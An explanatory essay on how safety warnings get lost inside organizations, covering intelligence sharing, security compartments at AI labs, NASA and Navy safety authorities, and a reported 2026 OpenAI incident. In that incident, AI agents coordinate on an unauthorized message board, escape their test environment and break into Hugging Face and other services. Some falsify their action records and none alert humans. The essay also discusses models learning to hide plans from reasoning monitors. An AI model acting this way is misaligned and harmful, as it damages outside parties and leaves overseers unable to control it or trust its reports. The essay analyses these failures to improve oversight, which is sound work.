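Search lets people look for information instead of waiting for someone to send it. If the New York agents could have searched the CIA's records for Mihdhar's name, they would have learned that a file existed even if they could not open it. For the most sensitive sources, though, even a file's title can reveal too much. People can also find only what others have filed. Before the June meeting, the FBI analyst searched a shared database for Mihdhar and found the NSA's reports but nothing about his visa, because the CIA had not circulated its reports on him. Searchers also have to know what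 to look for. The Minneapolis agents had never heard of the Phoenix memo, so they could have found it only if they had thought to search for other students at flight schools. A system that alerted both offices when their records resembled each other would have helped more, but it would also have produced many false matches.

Auditing makes broad access less dangerous because an agency can see when someone copies a quarter of a million cables. It works poorly against someone who reads a few documents a day. If monitoring software covered 4 million people with security clearances and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have to question 4,000 innocent people a year to find a handful of leakers.

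Staff who expect such questions may also stop reading outside their own work. In the summer of 2001, a CIA officer on loan to the FBI had a hunch about the meeting in Malaysia and asked an FBI analyst at the CIA to reread the old cables in her free time. Her informal review was how the government finally learned that Mihdhar and Hazmi had come to the United States. In an audit log, an analyst reading eighteen-month-old cables would look much like Teixeira reading intelligence unrelated to his job. Software can flag both, but a supervisor has to ask each of them why they were reading, without discouraging the analyst from doing it again.

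## Security compartments inside AI labs

After 2001, American intelligence agencies moved from need-to-know towards need-to-share, but AI labs are moving in the opposite direction. Many of them used to let researchers discuss each other's work freely, but their models and methods are now worth stealing, and a theft could itself be catastrophic. Rules that protect against theft can also prevent warnings from reaching colleagues.

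### What a thief would want

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals the file containing them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to drop its refusals, and the company that built it can neither monitor the stolen copy nor switch it off. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, advises labs to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, watch for insiders who misuse their access, and pay outsiders to attempt a break-in. It also defines five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable governments.

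Training methods are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND levels to these methods. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method does not give a thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Some of the most valuable methods take only a few sentences to explain, so an employee could reveal one in casual conversation. The RAND report therefore makes compartmentalization the "central organizing principle" of its advice.

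A secret is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one person leaks it that year is 63% if 1,000 employees know it and 4.9% if only 50 do.

An American jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged that a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model had shown the company's security to be too weak for dangerous capabilities. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI director, told US senators in April that American AI companies were vulnerable to both intruders and insiders, but that it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese progress rested solely on theft.

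The law also pushes labs towards secrecy. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models from theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the accompanying code of practice calls for access controls, safeguards against insiders, and measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), American trade-secret law protects only information whose owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A lab that let everyone read everything could lose that protection.

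Some researchers want much tighter secrecy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that labs do not protect their most advanced internal models as well as those models' abilities require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that developers and governments may need to keep some training methods from being published, and suggests studying the Manhattan Project's controls as a precedent. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) comes from the SL5 Task Force, which includes security engineers from the leading labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of choosing to. A lab that switched that fast would have little time to work out how to pass warnings across the new barriers.

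### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025, the Financial Times described tenting at OpenAI, citing unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the rules separated teams' code, data and even conversations, which slowed work and made collaboration harder. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, dates the first changes to the summer of 2024. They sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

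Tenting does little against distillation, because distillation uses model outputs, which OpenAI sells to its customers. It works better against an employee who copies files or talks too freely.

One person told the newspaper that during the strictest period, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later relaxed the rules, and the same person said more people were "being read in on the things they need to be" without learning the rest of a project. This let the company decide what to share piece by piece. Neither SiliconANGLE nor McKay mentions whether the shared information included test results or anomaly reports.

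Other labs have published commitments about protecting their models from theft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorize any access to the weights of its most capable models. Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. Meta promised in February 2025 to limit access to a core research team if a model reached its high-risk threshold. xAI promised in its August 2025 policy to have enough security to keep "critical model information" from a motivated thief without a government's backing. These commitments don't specify how far the companies divide staff by project, or who outside a restricted project may read its anomaly reports.

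### Four kinds of information in one tent

A tent, or security compartment, restricts access to all information about a project, but that information varies greatly in how useful it would be to a thief and how much a safety team needs it.

| Information | What a thief would gain | What a safety team would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model, ready to use | Little, if the team can run and study the model on a secure system |
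| Methods | Better models for years, given enough computing power | The background needed to interpret a result |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of the model's abilities and of gaps in its safeguards | The basis for judging whether the model is safe |
| Anomaly reports | Usually little, apart from any security hole that is still open | The warning itself |

Weights and anomaly reports are the easy cases. Hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights, so a lab can restrict them severely with little harm to safety. Anomaly reports are useful to more people in the lab and mostly less useful to a thief. Suppose a report describes how a model escaped its sandbox through a flaw in a file server and then tried to delete the log. A thief could use the flaw only until the company repairs it, and would gain little from knowing about the attempt to delete the log, which would greatly interest alignment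 researchers.

It is harder to decide which details of training methods should stay secret. If a training team starts rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks sensible, the model may learn to leave suspicious plans out of what it writes. A monitoring team that reads the reasoning would then find fewer warning signs and might conclude that the model had become safer. To avoid this mistake, the monitors need to know that training now rewards the content of the reasoning, but they don't need the full training recipe. That one fact would be worth little to a competitor. As at Oak Ridge, someone who understands both the hazard and the secret can usually describe the hazard without revealing the secret.

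A table of evaluation scores gives away little, but a transcript may contain working attack instructions written by the model. Labs can share the scores widely and let safety staff read the transcripts on a secure system.

An AI model could also steal a lab's information. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) counts AI systems with aims of their own among the possible attackers on a lab, and the RAND team warns that internal AI tools may reveal restricted information to people who lack clearance. A model that could read how staff had caught earlier models might learn how to avoid detection. This is a good reason to keep some anomaly reports away from AI agents, but not from human safety staff. Doing so makes monitoring harder, however, because labs increasingly rely on AI to read the logs.

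Organizations often treat incidents as highly secret. METR (2026) sorts the information companies give it into four classes and puts "internal incidents" in the most sensitive one, together with model architectures and training processes. That is reasonable for an outside organization, since news of an incident can badly embarrass a company. But a lab that used the same scheme for its own staff would restrict information that could warn them of risks as tightly as its technical secrets.

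### Safety staff outside the tent

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their security levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how the data affect another team's secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At Level 2, the two teams' managers arrange for her to get a summary.

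At Level 3, the recipe's project has a codeword. Someone cleared for the project writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two projects have never exchanged anything. Level 4 adds a second approver and a hidden mark that identifies each copy. At Level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through an office whose staff are not allowed to read technical material.

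Dr. Chen gets an answer at every level because she knows what to ask for, but nobody can ask for a warning they don't know exists. If the team working on the recipe noticed that its model had begun to cheat on tests, alignment researchers outside the project would learn of it only if someone on the project decided to tell them, and that person would have to get through the same barriers to do so.

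The monitoring would also flag the person a lab needs to combine weak evidence. The RAND team treats requests for material from several compartments as a possible sign of spying, but a reviewer collecting results from six evaluation teams would make the same kind of requests. At Level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, so a lab would have to make an exception to have such a reviewer.

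Two of the Level 4 measures would do harm if a lab applied them to anomaly reports. Expiring copies of data could destroy evidence before anyone saw its importance, and misinformation planted to trace leakers could mislead the people investigating a hazard. The RAND team wrote its framework to protect methods, and only one of the 20 experts it consulted had AI safety listed as a speciality. The team does recommend protecting whistleblowers, though for "security concerns (including insider abuses)".

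Compartments can also make a model safer. Banerjee and Aarne worry about insiders who tamper with training data so that a model secretly serves them. They recommend that labs divide data filtering among separate teams, so that no insider knows enough to get past every filter. They concede that this lowers productivity, which could make the filters worse, and that it gives more power to the few people who know the whole system.

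A lab can keep most of this protection and still let warnings out. In the example of the secret that 50 people know, clearing five safety specialists as well would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.4%. The lab could also have one reviewer read the anomaly reports from every tent with the methods removed. This would fit the RAND team's Level 4 aim of preventing any single insider from collecting a complete set of methods. As with the CIA's edited reports, the editor might remove something the reviewer needs, so the reviewer must be free to question a report's author directly.

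### Evaluators with partial access

Outside evaluators are in much the same position as uncleared staff, and they compartmentalize information too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only researchers working on that model's evaluation can see its outputs. If two labs' models behaved oddly in the same way, the researchers who noticed might not be able to tell each other.

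METR has reason to be careful, because attackers have targeted it and a lab that gives an evaluator full access has one more place to defend. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR researcher's key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. In May attackers probed METR's systems while a flaw exposed some unpublished data from sensitive models, although METR found no sign that they had read any.

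Labs therefore face a trade-off in how much to disclose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the range of options. At the minimum, a company gives evaluators a list of its safety mechanisms and the incident categories it tracks. At the maximum, it also discloses its filter thresholds, safety training data, and employee access rules. The minimum would be a poor way to learn of a new danger, because evaluators would not see events that fit none of the categories.

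Companies can show evaluators a lot without handing over a model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "gray-box" access, which might include a model's reasoning and samples of internal logs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

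Access can still be limited in time and scope. After the Hugging Face breach, METR's investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They examined events from 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions METR noted. But the scope left out earlier episodes in training, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that an OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board as early as May.

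### Safety findings that labs do not publish

Labs also withhold some safety research from each other and the public. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that it publishes most of its work on extinction-level risks, but that others might find publishing harder than he did. Steven Adler, who has left OpenAI, recalled pushback against research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that "strategic" papers on generative AI at Google DeepMind had to wait six months before publication. Two Anthropic researchers described more freedom, with teams weighing a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

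Much work probably goes unpublished because researchers lack time, and some findings should stay private. A paper on how to defeat a released model's safeguards would help attackers, and some researchers worry that models trained on published accounts of AI misbehaviour will learn to imitate it. Other reasons are less defensible, such as keeping a commercial advantage or hiding an unsolved problem. Whatever the reason, another lab may release a model that an unpublished technique would have made safer.

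In a 2025 study based on interviews with people in the self-driving car industry, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies kept crash data private partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. Some also feared that the data would reveal how their systems worked. AI labs could be tempted to keep anomaly reports private for the same reasons.

Computer security specialists have long argued against this kind of secrecy. They hold that a lock should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works, because outsiders who can inspect the design will find its flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces parallels between that debate and the one about openness in AI, including the value of criticism from a wider community. This principle has always allowed the key to be kept secret, so it does not imply that labs should publish everything. Model weights are more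 like the key, while a lab's methods for testing and monitoring are more like the lock, though a model that learned about those methods in training might learn to evade them.

In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. The published terms do not appear to cover techniques for fixing them.

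### Has tenting ever blocked a warning?

No publicly known case shows that tenting stopped a safety report at an AI lab. The Financial Times' sources complained that it slowed work and made collaboration harder, which makes such a failure plausible. The closest case involves the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board. Not For Private Gain attributes that failure to staff not understanding what they had seen, and does not blame clearance rules.

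Even if several reports had been blocked, outsiders would probably not hear of them. Staff outside the compartment don't know what they missed, and the author inside may believe that the right people have read the report. Anyone who did notice would have to describe a secret project to complain, and would know that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers over confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). The story of Oak Ridge became widely known only because Feynman told it decades later.

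The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that tenting has not blocked a report. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that tenting has blocked a report, and a 10% chance that a blocked report would become public. Hearing of no such case should lower the first estimate only to 47%.

A lab could learn much more by testing itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad samples in training data to check that the filters catch them. Similarly, a lab's safety leaders could give a team inside a security compartment a realistic but invented anomaly report, then measure how long the report takes to reach an outside reviewer and whether it still conveys the danger on arrival.

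## What OpenAI staff knew before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In early summer 2026, at least two groups of OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents had begun leaving each other messages on an unauthorized message board. In July, agents using such a board left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other outside services.

OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published on 26 August, gives enough dates for an outsider to work out roughly who knew what, but it explains much less about why people acted as they did. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains none of the employees' reasoning, so any account of their motives is inference.

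### Late May: a team sees the message board

The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed for its task. It left a note on an internal service that many agents shared, asking any agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, and had planned to keep many of them off the internet.

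By 26 May, some agents had broken the rules by accessing the internet, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or published any anomaly report from it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "knew in late May", but the evidence shows only that one team did.

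The sighting probably went no further because it did not fit any incident category. OpenAI acknowledged in August that such behaviour does not always count as a safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. Someone who saw a training agent leaving notes could reasonably have treated it as a badly designed task or a leak in the sandbox. This is a guess about what the team thought, but it is consistent with incident response leaders still not knowing about the board in July.

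Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training models. Its researchers later reread the agents' written reasoning and found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as passing on data the agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply during one of the training runs for the model that did most of the damage. Training had rewarded the behaviour. If the team's observation had reached someone who could change the training, OpenAI might have weakened the tendency before it tested the model.

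### 27 June: on-call staff let a test continue

In late June OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. On 26 June some of the agents gained administrator control of the shared service. The next day a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic in the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

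This time the warning had reached incident responders, who understood the main facts but did not discover the administrator control, which was then a day old. The warning failed because it did not meet their threshold for stopping a test.

Their threshold may have been so high because OpenAI wanted the agents to attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Traffic that would have alarmed a bank's security staff could have looked like a sign that the test was working. NASA had similarly come to see foam strikes as "in-family". OpenAI has not said whether its on-call staff reasoned this way.

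It is also unclear who, if anyone, decided to continue the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that the test could continue, whereas OpenAI uses the word "advised". If they only gave advice, either someone with more authority accepted it or the test continued without anyone deciding that it should.

### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

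Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it crash. An alert went off on 5 July, and this time the responders found signs of administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over two days they fixed the weaknesses they had found, and on 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July.

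This was a quick and competent response to a security problem. But OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time", even though responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. The information had therefore not passed from the staff who handled the June alert to the leaders of their own function, or from the team that saw the board in May to incident response.

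The June findings were probably not passed on to the people handling the July alert. The June alert had ended with advice to carry on, so it was probably treated as a closed case. The July alert was about a crashed service, so the people handling it would have had no obvious reason to search closed cases about network traffic. OpenAI's wording could also mean that some leaders had received the June findings without seeing why they mattered, which Vaughan would also count as structural secrecy.

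Because the responders treated the event as a security problem, they repaired the service and left the model unchanged. Three outside investigators later examined the agents' behaviour under terms that excluded OpenAI's response. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased every message on the old board. OpenAI's leaders had not yet learned that the board existed.

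OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of new agents. They reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, according to OpenAI's chronology, and were exchanging messages through the new copy of the service that afternoon. Many were versions of a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was available. An alignment researcher who knew about the board could have warned that erasing it would not change what the model had learned to do.

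OpenAI attributes the breach to impossible tasks, a model trained to be unusually persistent, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, which OpenAI checked while investigating the breach. Before the restart, some OpenAI staff knew that they had trained the model to persist, and others knew about the messages. None of these three facts is alarming alone. Someone who knew all three on 7 July would have had good reason to watch the agents closely, though that is easier to see now than it was then.

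### 11 to 20 July: how OpenAI learned of the breach

Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of them stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues think was probably due to an unexpected outside process. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI stopped them because of the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced a security incident. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody seems to have considered that OpenAI's agents might be responsible, although OpenAI's responders had seen agents attack internal systems twice in the previous three weeks.

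OpenAI discovered its connection to the breach because agents were also attacking its own infrastructure. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, so the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day, but did not disclose the message board until a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026).

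### The agents did not report it either

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Any of them could in principle have told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched some 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting people, but none did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, put the figure at about half a dozen cases in 1,200 records, or 0.5%, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*.

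The agents' written reasoning gives a few explanations for why they didn't report what they found. One agent noticed exposed credentials and concluded that reporting them was not its task. Another recognized a major security breach but concluded that there was no user to notify. None of the agents looked for a way to report, though Cotra points out that they had internet access and could have sent an email. Some raised concerns on the message board instead. One agent that found a private key in the logs called for urgent containment there, so its warning went to the agents causing the problem.

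Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and at least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, so ignorance does not explain what happened. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that their test instructions mentioned a way to report trouble. A lab could easily add one, though these agents had ignored other instructions and might have ignored that one too.

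The investigators' count may be inaccurate. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Agents had also falsified some of their recorded actions in at least 7% of the records. But if an agent had alerted a person, somebody at OpenAI or Hugging Face would probably have mentioned it.

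OpenAI was storing the agents' reasoning, which was often explicit about cheating and breaking rules and could have served as a warning. But nobody who could act on it was reading it, as with the incident reports at Mid Staffordshire.

### Judgement, schedule pressure and missing monitoring

Poor individual judgement explains part of what happened. On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network, and a more cautious responder would have stopped the test. But that shift's mistake does not explain why nobody passed on the May sighting, or why leaders lacked the facts in July. Several people would have had to make similar mistakes independently, so a common cause is more likely.

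Pressure to release models on time is one possible explanation, because executives cited it when they refused two employees' requests for better monitoring. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which summarized The New York Times report on the employees' emails, outside security researchers had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages. The company at first dismissed the researchers, the kind of neglect that Turner found before disasters.

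There is less evidence that schedule pressure affected the decisions in June and July. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack, and on 5 July responders took the service offline even though this interrupted other tests. No published evidence connects the executives' reply with the on-call staff's advice. Schedule pressure more plausibly caused harm earlier, by leaving the tests without the monitoring the two employees had asked for.

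OpenAI emphasizes the gaps in its monitoring. Before the breach, its automated checks of models' reasoning focused on staff who used AI for coding and covered research tests less. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents hid little in their reasoning, but it may be optimistic because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. Better monitoring also would not have solved the problem of May and June, when people had already seen the board.

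Structural secrecy best explains why leaders handled a compromise in early July without facts that their own responders had established. It is unclear whether those facts would have changed the decision to restart the tests. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If leaders had learned on 6 July that agents had been exchanging messages for eight weeks, they would have had a reason to keep the tests off until someone had studied the model. But OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control, and its executives had already refused to slow down for better monitoring. They might well have restarted the tests anyway and watched them more closely.

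Closer monitoring alone might have been enough, because the agents exchanged messages on the new copy of the service for about three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Staff looking for a message board could have found it in that time.

### OpenAI's escalation reforms

In its August report, OpenAI promises to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, to its existing incident plan. The procedure will have three main parts. Escalation triggers will define which behaviours staff must report and how severe each is. Named owners will be the teams that must take part in a response. Decision rights will specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The table applies these parts to the four moments when the warning could have changed what OpenAI did.

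| Moment in 2026 | What the new procedure would add | How the warning could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees the board | Unauthorized coordination between agents becomes a trigger for escalation | Staff may not recognize a few notes as coordination |
| 27 June: on-call staff advise continuing | Someone has a defined right to pause the test | That person may also think attacks are normal in a hacking test |
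| 5 July: leaders do not know of the board | Security and safety staff must both take part | The plan does not require anyone to search earlier alerts |
| 7 July: tests resume | Someone has a defined right to approve the restart | The approver may see only a summary of the repairs |

The triggers are the most direct answer to the failure in May, because a team would no longer have to decide whether a strange event was important enough to pass on. But OpenAI's examples are agents that try to get past boundaries, coordinate without permission or defeat another company's security, which closely follow the breach. The next dangerous behaviour may look different. The categories NASA wrote after Challenger did not help Columbia. A lab could reduce this risk by adding a trigger for anything staff see but cannot explain.

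OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would have made a larger difference to the decision of 27 June. The alert that day was genuine, so the rule would have pointed towards a pause, but only if the alert had been classified as one of the most severe. OpenAI is also working on tools to end tests automatically when paged staff do not respond, and to stop every test of a given type at once.

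None of this ensures that the person approving a restart knows the history. On 7 July the approver needed to know about the crash, the June alert and the May sighting, which different people had handled. The simplest addition would be to require anyone requesting a restart to list every earlier anomaly report involving the same model or system, including closed ones.

OpenAI writes that its usual safety governance has reviewed the investigation and the reforms, and describes the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not state in its report when either body first learned of the message board.

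### Other labs, regulators and the California lawsuit

The breach became public because another company noticed it. An unauthorized message board that harmed nobody outside OpenAI might have stayed unknown. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report on the wiki but would not say when. EU law requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

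Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. An outsider cannot tell from a refusal whether the people replying knew of other cases and kept quiet, or had not been told. Similarly, a legal reporting deadline helps only if someone inside the company has recognized an event as serious.

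Ifeng reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed comparable incidents, in which their models left test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. OpenAI was therefore not the only company that failed to detect such an incident, but the disclosures do not show whether staff at the other three had noticed early signs. The May sighting and the June alert at OpenAI have known dates. Without equivalent dates for the other companies, nobody can tell whether a warning was lost there or never existed.

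California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In its August report, OpenAI had instead attributed the misbehaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

The state can point to the employees' emails, the May sighting and the June alert as evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. OpenAI can reply that nobody had predicted an attack on another company, and that the signs are clearer in hindsight than they were to staff who had many other things to handle.

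The case may also raise whether a company legally knows something that its employees know only collectively. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a bank's knowledge could be the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to go that far, and *Bank of New England* was a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals. If a court applied the idea to OpenAI, the company could not defend itself by showing that the people who saw the message board had never told the people in charge.

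## Giving safety engineers independent authority

In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA transfer responsibility for the shuttle's safety requirements from the managers who had to launch it to a separate group of engineers, usually called an independent technical authority. Only that group could waive the requirements. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

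NASA had received similar advice after Challenger, but the safety office it created in response controlled only policy. In 1990 government auditors found that the safety offices at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. This had not changed by 2003, when shuttle managers "bought" as much safety work from the centres as they chose to pay for. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four posts at once, across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and so had to give independent assessments of work they had managed.

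### One power for each kind of loss

The Board listed eight minimum powers for the new authority. It wanted headquarters to fund the authority directly and to give it no responsibility for cost or schedule. Most of these provisions address a specific way NASA had lost warnings.

| Provision | The loss it addresses | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Own the technical standards | A team gradually loosens a limit that its own hardware has exceeded | The design did not permit foam strikes, but managers came to treat them as maintenance |
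| Be the only body that grants waivers | Outsiders never hear that a project has exempted itself | Mulloy waived his own launch constraint before six flights |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | A problem stays out of the records because the team considers it normal | The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly |
| Own the hazard reports and analyse trends | Weak evidence stays scattered | The problem database held only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies |
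| Analyse hazards across the whole shuttle | Each office studies only its own part | Responsibility for foam passed between the tank and orbiter offices |
| Verify launch readiness independently | Reviewers hear only what the team under review tells them | Headquarters did not learn in February 1985 that cold might damage the O-rings |
| Take money only from headquarters | Safety staff keep quiet because the programme pays them | Safety staff at the Columbia meetings mostly listened and agreed |

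The sole right to grant waivers probably does the most to bring information to the safety authority. Advisers who can only object must first find out about a problem. If a project cannot depart from a requirement without the authority's signature, its managers have to explain the problem to the authority and bring their evidence. Under NASA's old arrangement, managers had no such reason to explain themselves. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the craft and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

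Such an authority might have saved Columbia. It would probably have classed the large foam loss of October 2002 as an anomaly, and during Columbia's last flight it could have asked for images without convincing the programme that they were needed. But independence only helps engineers who are already worried, and few had worried about foam before that flight. Money for tests might therefore have mattered more than the right to object. After the accident, the Board's investigators fired a block of foam at one of the wing's carbon panels, and it broke a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across. An authority with its own budget could have ordered that test years earlier.

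### The Navy's submarines and reactors

The Board's main models came from the US Navy. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme for certifying that a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface if it starts to flood. Submarines had to stay within limits on depth and manoeuvres until the Navy had recertified them. A programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval both from the organization that owns the requirement and from a second one that checks compliance.

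Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause, because the Navy also changed its designs, shipyard practices and training.

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants from design to disposal and sets the limits within which the fleet runs them. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. If accidents happened on average once every 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower.

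Several of the office's practices make warnings less likely to be lost. Its contractors submit recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed written reports, and slides are not accepted instead. Its director serves for at least eight years. Leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody offers one, management must critique the proposal itself. The office had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident since 1996, while the Board found that NASA was not using its own accidents to train new engineers.

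The Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and sends a formal letter when it judges one ready for launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for expendable rockets checked this way, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. That comparison comes from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the two groups may not have flown similar rockets.

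The Board chose three organizations with good records and then looked at how they worked, so it could not tell how often organizations with independent authorities had done badly. It concluded that independence was one of the things the three had in common, which is a good reason to try it but does not show how much of their success it caused.

### The authority NASA built

The Board gave NASA time to create the authority. It required a detailed plan before the next launch and annual reports to Congress afterwards. In June 2004 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, brought in Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral who had briefed the Board on SUBSAFE. O'Keefe called the independent authority one of the Board's most difficult organizational recommendations, according to SpaceNews.

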